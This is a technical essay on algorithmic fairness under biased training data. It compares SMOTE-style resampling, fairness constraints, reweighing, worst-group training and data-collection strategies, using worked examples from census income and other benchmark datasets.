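Suppose one high-earning woman is 40 and works 45 hours a week, and another is 50 and works 55 hours. With λ = 0.3, SMOTE creates a woman who is 43 and works 48 hours. It labels her a high earner because the other two are, although a real woman of 43 with those hours may have a low income. Categories such as occupation have no midpoint, and a program that fills in each column separately can create impossible combinations, such as a wife who has never married.

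*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on SMOTE and related methods. When researchers compared their own new variant with SMOTE, the variant did better in 79 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. Independent studies found smaller gains, which shrank further when the underlying model was strong and its cutoff had been tuned.

The review also estimates that 37 percent of applications make the mistake of creating the synthetic records before setting aside test data. A synthetic training record can then include data from a person in the test set, which makes the model look better than it is. For a small group, a few such records could noticeably inflate the measured true positive rate.

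Even without that mistake, adding positive records raises everyone's estimated chance of a positive outcome. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, studied this in models made of many decision trees and advises recalibrating the scores if anyone will use them as probabilities. Recalibrating makes sense if the aim was only to help a model learn about a rare outcome. But if the aim was to equalize the groups, recalibrating each group against the original records would undo the change.

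Several variants of SMOTE aim at fairness. Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid (2026), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, compared nine of them on the Adult data with race as the protected attribute. They combined three targets for group sizes with three ways of choosing which real records to build on. The table gives the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's, and its true positive rate minus the other group's, for a logistic regression:

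| Target for group sizes | Real records used | Ratio of positive rates | True positive rate gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0.41 | −13 points | 82% |
| Same positive share in both groups | Random | 0.73 | +2 | 82% |
| | Near the cutoff | 1.21 | +19 | 82% |
| | Weighted by closeness to the cutoff | 2.46 | +33 | 80% |
| More positives in the disadvantaged group only | Random | 0.80 | +6 | 82% |
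| | Near the cutoff | 0.83 | +7 | 82% |
| | Weighted by closeness to the cutoff | 0.88 | +8 | 82% |
| All four combinations equally large | Random | 0.79 | +2 | 77% |
| | Near the cutoff | 0.76 | +1 | 77% |
| | Weighted by closeness to the cutoff | 2.23 | +40 | 80% |

Three of the nine variants overcorrected. At a ratio of 2.46, the group that used to get too few positive predictions gets them about two and a half times as often as the other group, although a smaller share of its members have high incomes. Accuracy barely changes, so someone who checked only accuracy would miss the reversal.

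Random sampling with the same share of positive examples in each group almost equalized the true positive rates, even though it was meant to achieve demographic parity. The ratio of 0.73 is compatible with equal opportunity because the base rates differ.

Making all four combinations of group and income level equally large lowered accuracy by 5 points in two of the three versions. It sets the share of high incomes to 50 percent in each group. If only 12 percent of a group have high incomes, this multiplies the odds of a high income in that group's training data by about seven, and the model predicts high incomes for many people who don't have them.

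The methods ranked differently across datasets. Sampling near the cutoff with equal positive shares came first for demographic parity in 9 of 15 tests, but it ranked seventh of ten on a measure that averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues conclude that no method was best on every measure. They also warn that synthetic records may not resemble real people and can lead to overfitting.

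Some programs replace the data entirely with synthetic records, but they still have to learn from the original sample. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) studies this with census records from five states, in which white people outnumber Black people by about ten to one. The program can generate any number of records for Black people, but it can base them only on the smaller number of real ones.

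For ordinary tables like the census data, Intharah and colleagues argue that a new SMOTE variant should have to outperform two simpler options, weighting the records and tuning the cutoff. The same standard would be sensible for the fairness variants. One possible advantage of resampling over setting a separate cutoff for each group is that it requires data on people's group membership only during training.

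## Fairness constraints and training for the worst-off group

A fairness constraint is a condition, such as equal opportunity, that a model must satisfy during training. It only narrows the choice of models, so it can't improve the fit to the training data. But if the data misrepresent the population, the model that fits them best may predict poorly for that population, and a constraint that rules it out can lead to a more accurate one. A fairness constraint can therefore be worth using even when accuracy is the only goal.

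Blum and Stangl prove that this can happen in their model, where the sample loses positive examples from a disadvantaged group B. In the earlier example, B has 900 members, half of them positive, and the sample keeps only a third of those positives. The optimal rule predicts positive for half of B and is wrong for a third of B's members. We can add a group A that also has 900 members and the same error rate, but complete records.

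| Rule | Errors in the sample (1,500 people) | Errors in the population (1,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule in both groups | 500 | 600 |
| Optimal rule in A, reject all of B | 450 | 750 |
| Reject everyone | 600 | 900 |
| Accept everyone | 900 | 900 |

Ordinary training picks the second rule, which has the fewest errors in the sample. That rule finds two-thirds of the positives in A and none in B, so an equal opportunity constraint excludes it. The optimal rule finds two-thirds of the positives in each group and has the fewest errors of the remaining rules. Choosing it instead raises accuracy in the population from 58 to 67 percent.

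Models are usually tested on held-out records from the same source as the training data. On that test, accuracy would be 70 percent without the constraint and 67 percent with it, so an analyst might conclude that the constraint had done harm.

### The recovery theorem

The theorem uses the general version of the model described earlier. In it, η is the chance that a person's outcome differs from the optimal rule's prediction, r is B's share of the population, β_POS and β_NEG are the chances that B's positives and negatives stay in the sample, and ν is the fraction of B's remaining positives that are labeled negative. Both optimal rules accept the same fraction of their group, so the two groups have equal base rates. The learner has unlimited data, can tell the groups apart, and finds the rule with the fewest errors on that data.

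Under these assumptions, training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier if

(1 − r) × (1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β_POS × (1 − 2ν) − η × β_NEG] > 0

and

(1 − r) × (1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β_NEG − η × β_POS × (1 − 2ν)] > 0

The proof first shows that the optimal rule satisfies the constraint on the biased data. Positives from B disappear or lose their label at random, so the rule finds the same fraction of the remaining positives as it would have found of all of them.

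Any other pair of rules with equal true positive rates may reject some people whom the optimal rules accept and accept some whom they reject. Blum and Stangl show that shrinking both kinds of difference together, while keeping the true positive rate fixed, lowers the number of errors in the sample. Eventually only one kind is left, and equal opportunity requires it to be the same size in both groups. The error rate then changes linearly with the size of that difference, so the minimum must be at one of the extremes, which are the optimal rules, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone.

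The first inequality means that the optimal rules beat rejecting everyone. Among the people these rules accept in A, positives outnumber negatives by a fraction 1 − 2η. The square bracket is the corresponding surplus for B in the biased records, which can be negative. The surplus in A must outweigh any deficit in B. The second inequality means that the optimal rules also beat accepting everyone.

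In the example, the surplus in A is one-third and the deficit in B is one-ninth, so the constraint works unless B is more than 75 percent of the population. Beyond that point, ordinary training would reject everyone in B and classify A properly, while constrained training rejects everyone in both groups, which makes A worse off without helping B.

The conditions are easy to meet when the disadvantaged group, B, is small. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below one-quarter, they hold for any amount of missing data and label bias, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain.

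### Why the choice of constraint matters

Other remedies work in fewer cases, even in this simple model:

| Remedy | Missing records | Wrong labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalized odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting B to match A's base rate | Works | Works | Can fail |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

("Works" means under conditions like those of the theorem.)

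Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong because it also compares false positive rates. Suppose B has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and 20 of the positives are labeled negative. A perfect rule accepts all 100 positives, so according to the labels it accepts 20 of 120 negatives. Its measured false positive rate is 17 percent in B and zero in A, so the constraint excludes it.

Demographic parity fails even when people are perfectly predictable. Suppose half of each group is positive, and the sample loses half of B's positives, leaving B with 50 positives and 100 negatives. The perfect rule accepts a third of B's records in the sample and half of A's. If A is the larger group, the way to equalize these rates with the fewest errors is to accept 25 of B's negatives.

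Demographic parity can still work if the analyst measures acceptance rates on the original population instead of the biased sample. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives conditions under which a demographic parity constraint recovers the optimal rule. The example above meets those conditions, so it is consistent with the paper's result only if the paper's acceptance rates refer to the original population. Measuring them this way is often practical because it doesn't require knowing outcomes. A bank could use all its applicants, including those it refused.

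The reweighting in the table gives more weight to B's positives until the two groups have the same base rate. Suppose B has 60 positives and 180 negatives, the sample omits two-thirds of the negatives, and half of the positives are mislabelled as negative. The data then contains 30 labelled positives among 120 people, or 25 percent, which is the same as the true rate, so the method changes nothing. But half of the people whom the perfect rule accepts are now labelled negative, and any further mislabelling would make a learner reject all of B. Equal opportunity still works here because it doesn't use the base rate to estimate the size of the bias.

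### Testing the assumptions on the census-income data

The assumption of equal base rates is the hardest to accept. In the Adult data, 30.4 percent of men and 10.9 percent of women have the high-income label. If that gap is real, the Bayes-optimal classifier usually doesn't satisfy equal opportunity, so training under that constraint usually can't recover the classifier.

In the invented example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women and scores of 0.6 and 0.1, the model gives everyone the correct probability, makes 350 errors, and finds 80 percent of high-earning men and 40 percent of high-earning women. Raising the women's rate to 80 percent would mean predicting a high income for 600 women with a score of 0.1, which adds 480 errors. Lowering the men's rate to 40 percent would mean predicting a low income for half of the men with a score of 0.6, which adds only 40. Constrained training therefore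 results in the second option, which satisfies equal opportunity but makes the model less accurate and finds no more high-earning women.

Most of the recorded gap probably comes from the wives missing from the file, so the assumption may be roughly right for the existing label. It would still be wrong for predicting individual incomes.

But the theorem also requires the missing positives to resemble the remaining ones, and the missing women are nearly all wives. Wives make up about 63 percent of the high-earning women in the file and would make up about 92 percent if the missing women were restored. A model that identified 60 percent of high-earning wives and 20 percent of other high-earning women would have a true positive rate for women of 45 percent in the file and 57 percent in the restored population. Equalizing the rates in the file would therefore leave them unequal in the restored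 population, which is the residual unfairness that Kallus and Zhou describe.

The groups also differ in how predictable they are. Logistic regression is wrong for about 7 percent of the women in the Adult data and 19 percent of the men, while the theorem uses one η for everybody. Sharma and Deshpande relax this by letting η vary between people, as long as it stays below some limit under one-half and the base rates remain equal. The optimal rule can still violate equal opportunity under these conditions, although they treat it as automatically satisfied. Suppose the optimal rule accepts half of each group and is wrong for 20 percent of A and 10 percent of B, with each group's errors split evenly between accepted and rejected people. Both base rates are 50 percent, yet the rule finds 80 percent of the positives in A and 90 percent in B, so the constraint would exclude it. The extension must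 therefore also assume equal true positive rates.

Two of their other extensions drop the artificial noise. One concerns a classifier that may decline to predict, at a fixed penalty, when a person's chance of the outcome is too close to 50 percent. If that classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the people it classifies, and the theorem's two inequalities hold, constrained training on the biased data gives those people the same predictions. In practice, it seems sensible to use the result this way and have people decide the uncertain cases.

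The other extension covers any family of rules, provided the best rule stays best under small distortions of the data. But the sample must keep positives and negatives from B at nearly the same rate. If the best rule stays best under distortions of up to 5 percent, for example, the two rates can differ by at most 5 percent. Losing two-thirds of a group's high earners is far outside that range.

### Groups in the wrong proportions

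A sample can represent the people within each group accurately but contain the groups in the wrong proportions. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) studies fairness constraints in this setting. It assumes that, within each group, every rule has the same error rate in the sample as in the population, so only the mix of groups changes.

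For a constraint that equalizes error rates between two groups, they find the exact point at which it stops helping. Write M and m for the error rates of the sample's majority and minority without the constraint, and c for the shared rate with it. If the minority has the higher error rate, the constraint lowers accuracy in the population whenever the majority's true share is above

(m − c) / (m − M)

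In the earlier example with one threshold for two groups, ordinary training on a sample that is mostly A sets the threshold at 0.5, which gives an error rate of zero in A and 20 percent in B. The constraint moves the threshold to 0.4, where the error rate is 10 percent in both groups. The formula gives (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.2 − 0), or one-half, so the constraint raises accuracy only if A, the majority in the sample, is less than half of the population. If A is 60 percent of the population, the constraint raises the overall error rate from 8 to 10 percent.

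Maity and colleagues also construct a case in which the best rule for the population is fair and the constraint still makes predictions worse. The example in which B exceeds 75 percent of the population shows how this can happen. Rejecting everyone is also fair, and it fits the biased data better than the best rule does. The constraint limits training to fair rules, but training still chooses among them by their fit to the biased data.

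Training with constraints like equalized odds can provably recover the best rule for the population if that rule is fair and the overall share of each outcome is the same in the sample as in the population. This holds however much the mix of groups within each outcome differs between the two. In a simulation, one group was half of the population but as little as 2 percent of the training data. At 2 percent, the ordinary model misclassified nearly everyone in one of the four combinations of group and outcome, and its accuracy was about 75 percent. The constrained model was almost as accurate as with balanced data.

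They then tested this on the COMPAS records, with four groups defined by sex and by whether the defendant was white. The table gives the accuracy of a logistic regression with a strict equalized odds constraint and with a loose one:

| | Groups equally represented in the test data | Test data like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Strict constraint | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Loose constraint | 63.4% | 66.8% |

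The Adult data showed the same pattern. These results support the theory, but the balanced test data apparently represent a population in which every group has the same base rate, because the resampling made the groups equal while keeping the overall share of each outcome fixed. In the Adult data, that would mean a country where women have high incomes as often as men. The constraint helps in such a population, but the experiment doesn't show that the actual population is like that.

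### Fair classifiers under injected bias

In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) tested how well existing fair classifiers perform when their training data are deliberately corrupted. They used the Adult, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing datasets and a synthetic one. From each training set they removed positive and negative examples of the disadvantaged group, keeping between 10 and 100 percent of each in steps of 10, which gave 100 combinations. In ten further settings, they flipped between 0 and 90 percent of the group's positive labels. They left the test data unchanged and repeated every experiment five times.

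In a comparison of nine fairness methods, most from the toolkit AI Fairness 360, many became both less accurate and less fair as the damage to the training data increased. Some ended up less fair than a logistic regression with no fairness method. The plain regression was relatively stable, and when trained on undamaged data, it was often both more accurate and fairer than fairness methods trained on damaged data.

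Three methods remained stable on the Adult data and the others:

- Reweighing, the method of Kamiran and Calders.
- Adaptive reweighing, which trains a model, checks its predictions against a fairness constraint, adjusts the weights and trains again.
- Exponentiated gradient, which also trains a series of models on weighted records. After each one it raises the penalty for whatever part of the constraint the model violates. To make a prediction, it picks one of the models at random.

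The last two were usually also fairer than plain reweighing. A version of exponentiated gradient that returns a single model was very unstable, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness may help when data are biased. This is plausible because a random mixture of models can meet a constraint that none of the models meets alone. However, randomness also means that two identical applicants may get different predictions.

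The Adult data show why reweighing is so stable. If the file keeps only a tenth of its 1,769 high-earning women, their share among women falls from 10.9 to 1.2 percent. But reweighing sets the rate for both sexes to the overall rate, which falls only from 23.9 to 21.4 percent. The weights offset nearly all the effect of the missing records by counting each remaining high-earning woman about 18 times instead of about twice.

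Reweighing steers the model towards nearly the same rate for women whether or not the data are damaged. That rate is twice the one in the original file, so reweighing gives a stable result without recovering the original rate.

Sharma and colleagues also prove a bound for reweighing that holds even when very few positives remain. Let α be the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome divided by the size of the largest. With enough records, the expected loss of the reweighed model is at most 16/α³ times the lowest possible loss, plus a small error. In the Adult data, α is 1,769/22,732, or 0.078, and 16/α³ is about 34,000. An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the bound isn't useful for this dataset. It is more informative about sample size, because the number of records it requires grows with 1/β², where β is the fraction of positives kept. Keeping a tenth of the positives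 therefore requires 100 times as many records as keeping all of them.

### Why small samples weaken the same methods

Zhioua and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about reweighing. They say that methods for reducing bias work only when the training set is large and represents every group well. They tested reweighing and GerryFair, which adds fairness constraints to training, on data where 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women had the positive outcome.

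Their detailed results are closer to those of Sharma and colleagues than that advice suggests. With reweighing, the gap between groups shrank towards zero as the sample grew, so a small sample weakened the method. But when they fixed the sample at 1,000 records and varied the mix of men and women, reweighing kept the gap close to zero even at the extremes. GerryFair worked when both groups were well represented but widened the gap at the extremes. It wasn't among the stable methods in Sharma and colleagues' study either.

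Reweighing tolerated lopsided groups in both studies, which differ mainly in how much data they used. The training portion of the Adult data has complete records for roughly 9,800 women, about 1,100 of them high earners. Sharma and colleagues still had about 110 high-earning women after their harshest cut. Zhioua and colleagues used samples with as few as a handful of women, or a few dozen people in total.

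Constraints are especially unreliable with so few people because the learner has to estimate each group's error rates from the training records. If a sample contains one high-earning woman, the true positive rate for women is either 0 or 100 percent, and a model can satisfy equal opportunity by memorizing her record. Reweighing, by contrast, needs only four counts. GerryFair probably failed because it also multiplies a group's gap by roughly the group's share of the data before checking the constraint, so a 50-point gap for a group with 1 percent of the records counts as about half a point.

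Someone with a few hundred records should probably not rely on either kind of method. Someone with many thousands could reasonably choose reweighing or exponentiated gradient to get a model whose fairness doesn't depend much on how the data were damaged.

### Minimizing the largest group error

Worst-group training doesn't require groups to have equal error rates. It looks for the rule f whose worst group does as well as possible:

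minimize over f: the largest of L₁(f), L₂(f), …, L_k(f)

Here L_g(f) is the average loss of f on group g. This is a form of distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst of a set of possible populations. In this case, the set contains every mix of the k groups. The loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

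A common algorithm gives each group a weight, then alternates between improving the model on the weighted data and updating the weights. Each update multiplies a group's weight by e^(s × L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and s is a small positive number, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with high losses count more in training until their losses fall.

In the example with one threshold, suppose the groups start with equal weights and the threshold is at 0.5. Group A has no errors, while group B has an error rate of 20 percent, so B's weight grows and the threshold moves down. If the threshold went to 0.3, A would have an error rate of 20 percent and B would have no errors, so the weights would shift back. With small steps, the threshold settles near 0.4, the compromise described earlier.

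Training for the worst-off group is useful when people's chance of entering the sample depends only on their group and nobody knows those chances. A threshold of 0.4 has an error rate of 10 percent whatever the mix of groups A and B, while the error rate at a threshold of 0.5 could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. The analyst doesn't need population figures or importance weights, but the method lowers accuracy if the sample was representative after all.

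Very small groups remain a problem. A flexible model can bring its training loss on ten people to zero by memorizing them, and the algorithm then stops prioritizing their group even if the model does badly on new members. Measuring group losses on separate records helps, but a small group has few records to set aside.

### Why worst-group training can't repair outcome-dependent selection

The guarantee requires each group's loss to be the same in the sample as in the population, which Maity and colleagues also assume. Outcome-dependent selection violates this condition. In the example of 1,000 women, where the sample lost two-thirds of the high earners, the correct model has an error rate of 5.8 percent in the sample, while the model that misses most high earners has a rate of 3.7 percent. Worst-group training uses only these sample rates, so it favors the wrong model for women.

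Training for the worst-off group may not prioritize women. Models make more errors on men in the Adult census-income data, so men are the worst-off group if the loss is the error rate. Removing high-earning women from the training data makes women appear even easier to predict, so the algorithm gives them less weight.

Defining the groups by both sex and outcome gets around the bias, because losing high-earning women at random doesn't change the model's error rate among those who remain. But it also changes the algorithm's objective, so that mistakes about 114 high earners matter as much as mistakes about 886 low earners. For the women alone, the best rule by this standard predicts high incomes for the 120 most promising women and for about a fifth of the rest, chosen at random. It misclassifies 25 percent of high earners and the same share of low earners, so its accuracy is 75 percent, compared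 with 92 percent for the correct model. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missing high earners might accept that, but it doesn't recover the Bayes-optimal classifier.

A broader version of the method drops the groups and guards against every selection rule up to some strength. Suppose the analyst knows only that nobody's importance weight exceeds 2.8, which is about right for the high earners in this sample. In the worst case, every mistake falls on someone with that weight, so the error rate in the population could be 2.8 times the rate in the sample. This gives limits of about 16 percent for the correct model and 10 percent for the wrong one. Both limits are valid, but the method still picks the wrong model, because it multiplies every model's error rate by the same number. (Other losses can change the ranking, though nothing ensures that they change it in the right direction.)

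Training for the worst case uses no information about which people are missing from the data. An equal opportunity constraint adds some through the assumption that the best rule finds positives equally well in both groups. Population figures or a small set of trustworthy records can provide this information more directly.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, apply the last approach to wrong labels. Their method learns a weight for each training record, favouring records that lead to good predictions on a small clean dataset, and pulls the models for different groups towards a common centre. They tested it on photographs of faces after corrupting the gender labels. In one collection, grouped by whether people wore heavy makeup, ordinary training reached 82.1 percent accuracy with an equal-opportunity gap of 19 points under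 the strongest corruption. One version of the method raised accuracy to 85.9 percent and cut the gap to 5 points.

When the researchers replaced the clean labels with guesses from a model trained on outside data, accuracy was 84.7 percent and the gap was 10 points. On a second dataset, even with clean labels, the same version raised accuracy by less than 2 points and left the gap at about 30 points.

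## Collecting more data and deciding whom it should represent

Weights and constraints can't add information that the training records lack, so the obvious alternative is to collect records from the people who are missing. This has worked in heart medicine. The Framingham Heart Study, begun in 1948, gave doctors a formula for estimating patients' risk of heart disease, but nearly all of the original participants were white. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the formula was inaccurate for patients of other races. When researchers kept the same risk factors but recalculated the formula from racially diverse data, it worked about equally well across racial groups.

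Income prediction seems to be harder to fix this way.

### From 50,000 records to 1.6 million

Ding and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on their reconstruction of the Adult data and on ACSIncome, and compared how many high earners each model found:

| | 1994 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
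| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

With 32 times as many records, the model found more of the high earners in both groups. The increase was larger for white people, so the gap between the groups widened.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the year, the survey and the label changed too. For many married people, the label describes the couple's income in the 1994 data but one person's income in the 2018 data. A cutoff of $50,000 was also much harder to reach in 1994, and the gap depends on the cutoff.

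The 3.3-point increase could also be due to chance. If the 1994 test set was as small as in Ding and colleagues' other experiments, the 11.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points. The result is good evidence that a huge dataset can leave a large gap, but it only weakly suggests that the gap grew. Training on random subsets of ACSIncome of different sizes would be a cleaner test.

According to Ding and colleagues, the gap persists because ten census answers don't determine a person's income. Two accountants of the same age, with the same schooling and hours, may earn $45,000 and $60,000. A picture of a cat, however, contains everything needed to recognise a cat, so with enough data the errors can approach zero for every group, and any gap disappears. As an example from image recognition, Ding and colleagues cite the improvement that IBM reported for darker-skinned women after *Gender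 Shades*.

Suppose a model has unlimited data and learns everyone's exact chance of having a high income. It predicts a high income for anyone whose chance is above 50 percent, so it misses every high earner whose chance is lower. Suppose it misses 34 percent of White high earners and 48 percent of Black high earners, perhaps because a larger share of the Black high earners work in occupations where high pay is unusual. More records won't reduce this 14-point gap, though more informative inputs might.

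Ding and colleagues overstate the contrast with images, since a photograph isn't always enough to determine a person's gender, nor an X-ray a diagnosis. But their point about income is sound, and it agrees with the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that unlimited Adult records would close only part of the gap between women and men.

Ding and colleagues also conjecture that well-tuned tree models already come close to the lowest possible error on these datasets. If so, no other method of equalizing the groups would do better than giving each group its own threshold, and the remaining question is who should bear the errors.

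### Adding people at random

Zhioua and colleagues avoided the changes of year and survey by drawing all their records from one source. In the experiment described earlier, the gap between the sexes grew by nearly every measure as they added randomly chosen women to a small sample from a Dutch census. The men's results stayed about the same on average, so the gap grew because the women's results changed. The pattern was similar with other datasets and types of model.

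They then kept 100 women and added men. The gap grew again, so the cause can't be peculiar to the added women. In both experiments, sex contributed more to the model's predictions as the numbers of men and women became more equal. As in the earlier example with two women, a model needs enough records of both sexes before it can reproduce the difference between them.

These samples are tiny, with 200 people at most, so they don't show what happens when a group goes from 10,000 records to 20,000. (Adding badly labelled records may also do harm.)

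### Adding only people with the positive outcome

The gap shrank when Zhioua and colleagues added only women with the positive outcome. They conclude that balancing the data by outcome works better than adding members of the smaller group regardless of outcome.

This is outcome-dependent selection, which also does damage when it happens by accident. Suppose 11 percent of women have high incomes. A sample of two random women and 98 chosen because they are high earners consists almost entirely of high earners, so the ratio s₁/s₀ in the odds formula is about 450. A model that uses sex and fits the sample would give a score of about 82 percent to a woman whose true chance of a high income is 1 percent. Sex contributed more to the predictions in this experiment as well, presumably because the model had learned to favour women.

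Choosing people by outcome is appropriate when it replaces people the sample lost earlier. In the earlier example, the sample kept only 38 of 114 high-earning women, along with 886 low-earning women. Recruiting 76 more high-earning women would restore their true share of 11.4 percent, while recruiting 200 would raise it to 21 percent, nearly twice the true figure. The collector therefore needs an outside source, such as tax records, to know when to stop. Recruiting past the true share has the same effect as reweighing and needs the same kind of justification.

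Researchers can also recruit extra positives and then correct the resulting distortion in the scores. If they know that high earners were four times as likely as low earners to enter the sample, they can divide the learned odds by four, which turns a score of 50 percent into 20 percent. Epidemiologists do something similar when they study rare diseases. The model gets more examples of the people for whom it most needs data, but the correction also restores any real gap between the groups.

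### When one group is harder to predict

Borza and colleagues give a theory for how many people to sample from each group. Each person has a single input x, which could be a score that combines many answers. A person in group g has the positive outcome if

x + ε ≥ θ_g

where θ_g is the group's threshold and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ_g. The model estimates each group's threshold from n_g records. An average of n_g noisy values is typically off by σ_g × √(2/(π × n_g)), and Borza and colleagues take the difference between the two groups as the expected unfairness:

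expected unfairness = √(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

This is zero when n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². The right ratio of sample sizes therefore depends on how noisy the groups are, not on their shares of the population.

Suppose the outcomes in group B are twice as noisy as those in group A, and there is money for 1,000 records. The formula gives 800 records from B and 200 from A. If B is 20 percent of the population, a proportional sample has 200 from B and 800 from A, and the estimated threshold for B will typically be four times as far off as the one for A. (Rolf and colleagues' allocation rule minimizes the average error, so it generally gives a different split.) When the difference in noise is extreme, the required ratio of B records to A records can exceed the total number of records the budget covers, and then no affordable sample makes the formula zero.

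The theory's formula measures only how far the thresholds are from their correct values, which leaves out a large part of the problem. With enough records from both groups, that distance approaches zero whatever the mix of groups. But people near the threshold are hard to classify even when the threshold is exactly right, and a noisier group has more of these errors. A sample that satisfies the formula can therefore still lead to unequal error rates, as in the 2018 income data.

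Borza and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in experiments on the Adult data. They trained gradient-boosted trees on samples of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 percentage points, separately for sex, race and age. Changing the share had little effect on either group's results unless one group was missing altogether, and the gaps in true positive rates remained.

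Making the model more flexible helped more than changing the mix. When Borza and colleagues allowed deeper trees and more training rounds, the gap between women and men generally narrowed at every mix, and overall accuracy tended to improve. In Chen and colleagues' terms, part of the gap came from a simple model fitting one sex poorly. AUROC fell moderately at the highest settings, and Borza and colleagues warn that flexibility won't always help. A more flexible model is still cheap to try before paying for new records.

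### Recruiting people through hospitals

A researcher who wants more members of a group can rarely draw them at random from the whole population. Medical projects, for instance, recruit through hospitals. Borza and colleagues simulated this with 48,612 intensive-care records. They first drew samples of 2,000 from all the hospitals together, varying the groups' shares. Raising a group's share improved predictions for that group or left them no worse. Some mix made predictions equally good across age groups, but for ethnicity and sex, predictions were better for the same group at every mix.

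They then built the samples by choosing hospitals, as a real project would. Raising the share of one ethnic group or sex above its share of the test data made predictions worse for every group.

The likely reason is that a few hospitals had to supply most of the records. Suppose a project wants more Hispanic patients and finds them at two hospitals near the Mexican border. Those patients may differ from Hispanic patients in Chicago in age, insurance and reasons for admission, and the other patients at the two hospitals are also unusual. The sample has the intended number of Hispanic patients but misrepresents both them and the other patients. Adding people this way corrects underrepresentation, which is often harmless, but makes selection depend on the inputs too, and perhaps on the outcome.

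Borza and colleagues offer an algorithm for collecting a sample with a chosen mix of people. It estimates who is likely to respond at each site, picks the site that would bring the sample closest to the target, and updates the estimate after each batch. A version that divides each batch among several sites did nearly as well as a method that was given every site's makeup in advance. The algorithm solves the problem of getting the right number of people from each group, but the models trained on its samples had the same problem as before.

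They also tested the opposite approach, which ignores the target mix and collects records for whichever group currently has the worse predictions. This approach often oversampled the majority, which can be the harder group to predict, as men are in the Adult data.

### What "representative" can mean

People use the word for quite different samples. Suppose a group is 10 percent of a country's population and 40 percent of the population of the city where a bank will use a model, and the bank can afford 10,000 records:

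| Sample | Records from the group | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the country | 1,000 | Gives correct national averages without weights |
| Equal numbers from each group | 5,000 | Allows precise comparisons between groups |
| Matched to the city | 4,000 | Resembles the people the model will be used on |

If 12 percent of the group have high incomes, the proportional sample includes 120 of its high earners. As test data, it estimates the group's true positive rate with a margin of error of about 9 points. The equal sample includes 600 high earners from the group and cuts the margin to 4 points. An auditor who wants to know whether the model treats the group badly should prefer the equal sample, even though it doesn't resemble any actual population.

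The bank can choose people for precision and later weight their records to match a population, so the choice is not entirely final. In the equal sample, a weight of 0.2 for each record from the minority and 1.8 for each of the others restores the national proportions. By Kish's formula, the weighted sample then estimates national averages about as precisely as a simple random sample of 6,100 records. This loss of precision is modest given that the equal sample has five times as many records from the minority as a proportional one.

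A sample with the right proportions can still misrepresent the city. If the bank fills its quota of 4,000 with people from elsewhere in the country, their jobs and incomes may differ from those of the city's residents.

Formal definitions can miss such differences. Borza and colleagues measure how representative a dataset is by the distance between its average characteristics and a target. If the target is 30 percent men and 70 percent young people, a dataset with 25 percent men and 60 percent young people is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 away. By this measure, a sample of 50 white women and 50 Black men perfectly matches a target of half women and half Black people, although it includes no Black women. Borza and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset can match the target's averages and still have a quite different distribution.

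*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* defines a representative dataset as one that supports an accurate model for the target population. This definition comes closest to what people usually care about, but checking it requires training a model and testing it on trustworthy data from that population, rather than just counting records.

### Sampling errors in census surveys

Even a carefully designed proportional sample gives worse information about small groups. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (Ko, Ziani and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in the American Community Survey, the source of ACSIncome. The survey gets about 1.98 million completed interviews a year.

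Ko and colleagues simulated a survey of 1 percent of Nebraska's population, with interviews allocated in proportion to the size of each racial group, and estimated average incomes. The error for the state as a whole was well within the target. Errors for Native American, Black and Asian people were systematically larger than for White people and often exceeded the limits that the Census Bureau's 90 percent confidence level implies. (The actual survey interviews people in small communities at higher rates, so its errors may follow a somewhat different pattern.)

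The variance of an estimated average is C/n, where n is the number of people interviewed from the group and C depends on how much their incomes vary. Ko and colleagues combine this with Chebyshev's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution. To keep the chance of an error larger than γ below α, it is enough to interview

n ≥ C / (α × γ²)

people from the group. If incomes have a standard deviation of $50,000, and the survey should be off by more than $5,000 at most 10 percent of the time, the answer is 1,000 people. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 270, so the bound is cautious.) The group's size in the population appears nowhere in the formula. A 1 percent sample reaches 1,000 people in a group of 100,000, but only 100 in a group of 10,000.

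Ko and colleagues therefore propose setting an error limit for each group and finding the cheapest survey that meets all the limits. Their method takes into account that some groups answer phone calls and emails less often, and that home visits get more answers but cost more. They also found that the random noise an agency adds to population counts to protect privacy can help small groups, because the adjustments made after adding the noise tend to raise small counts, so those groups get more interviews.

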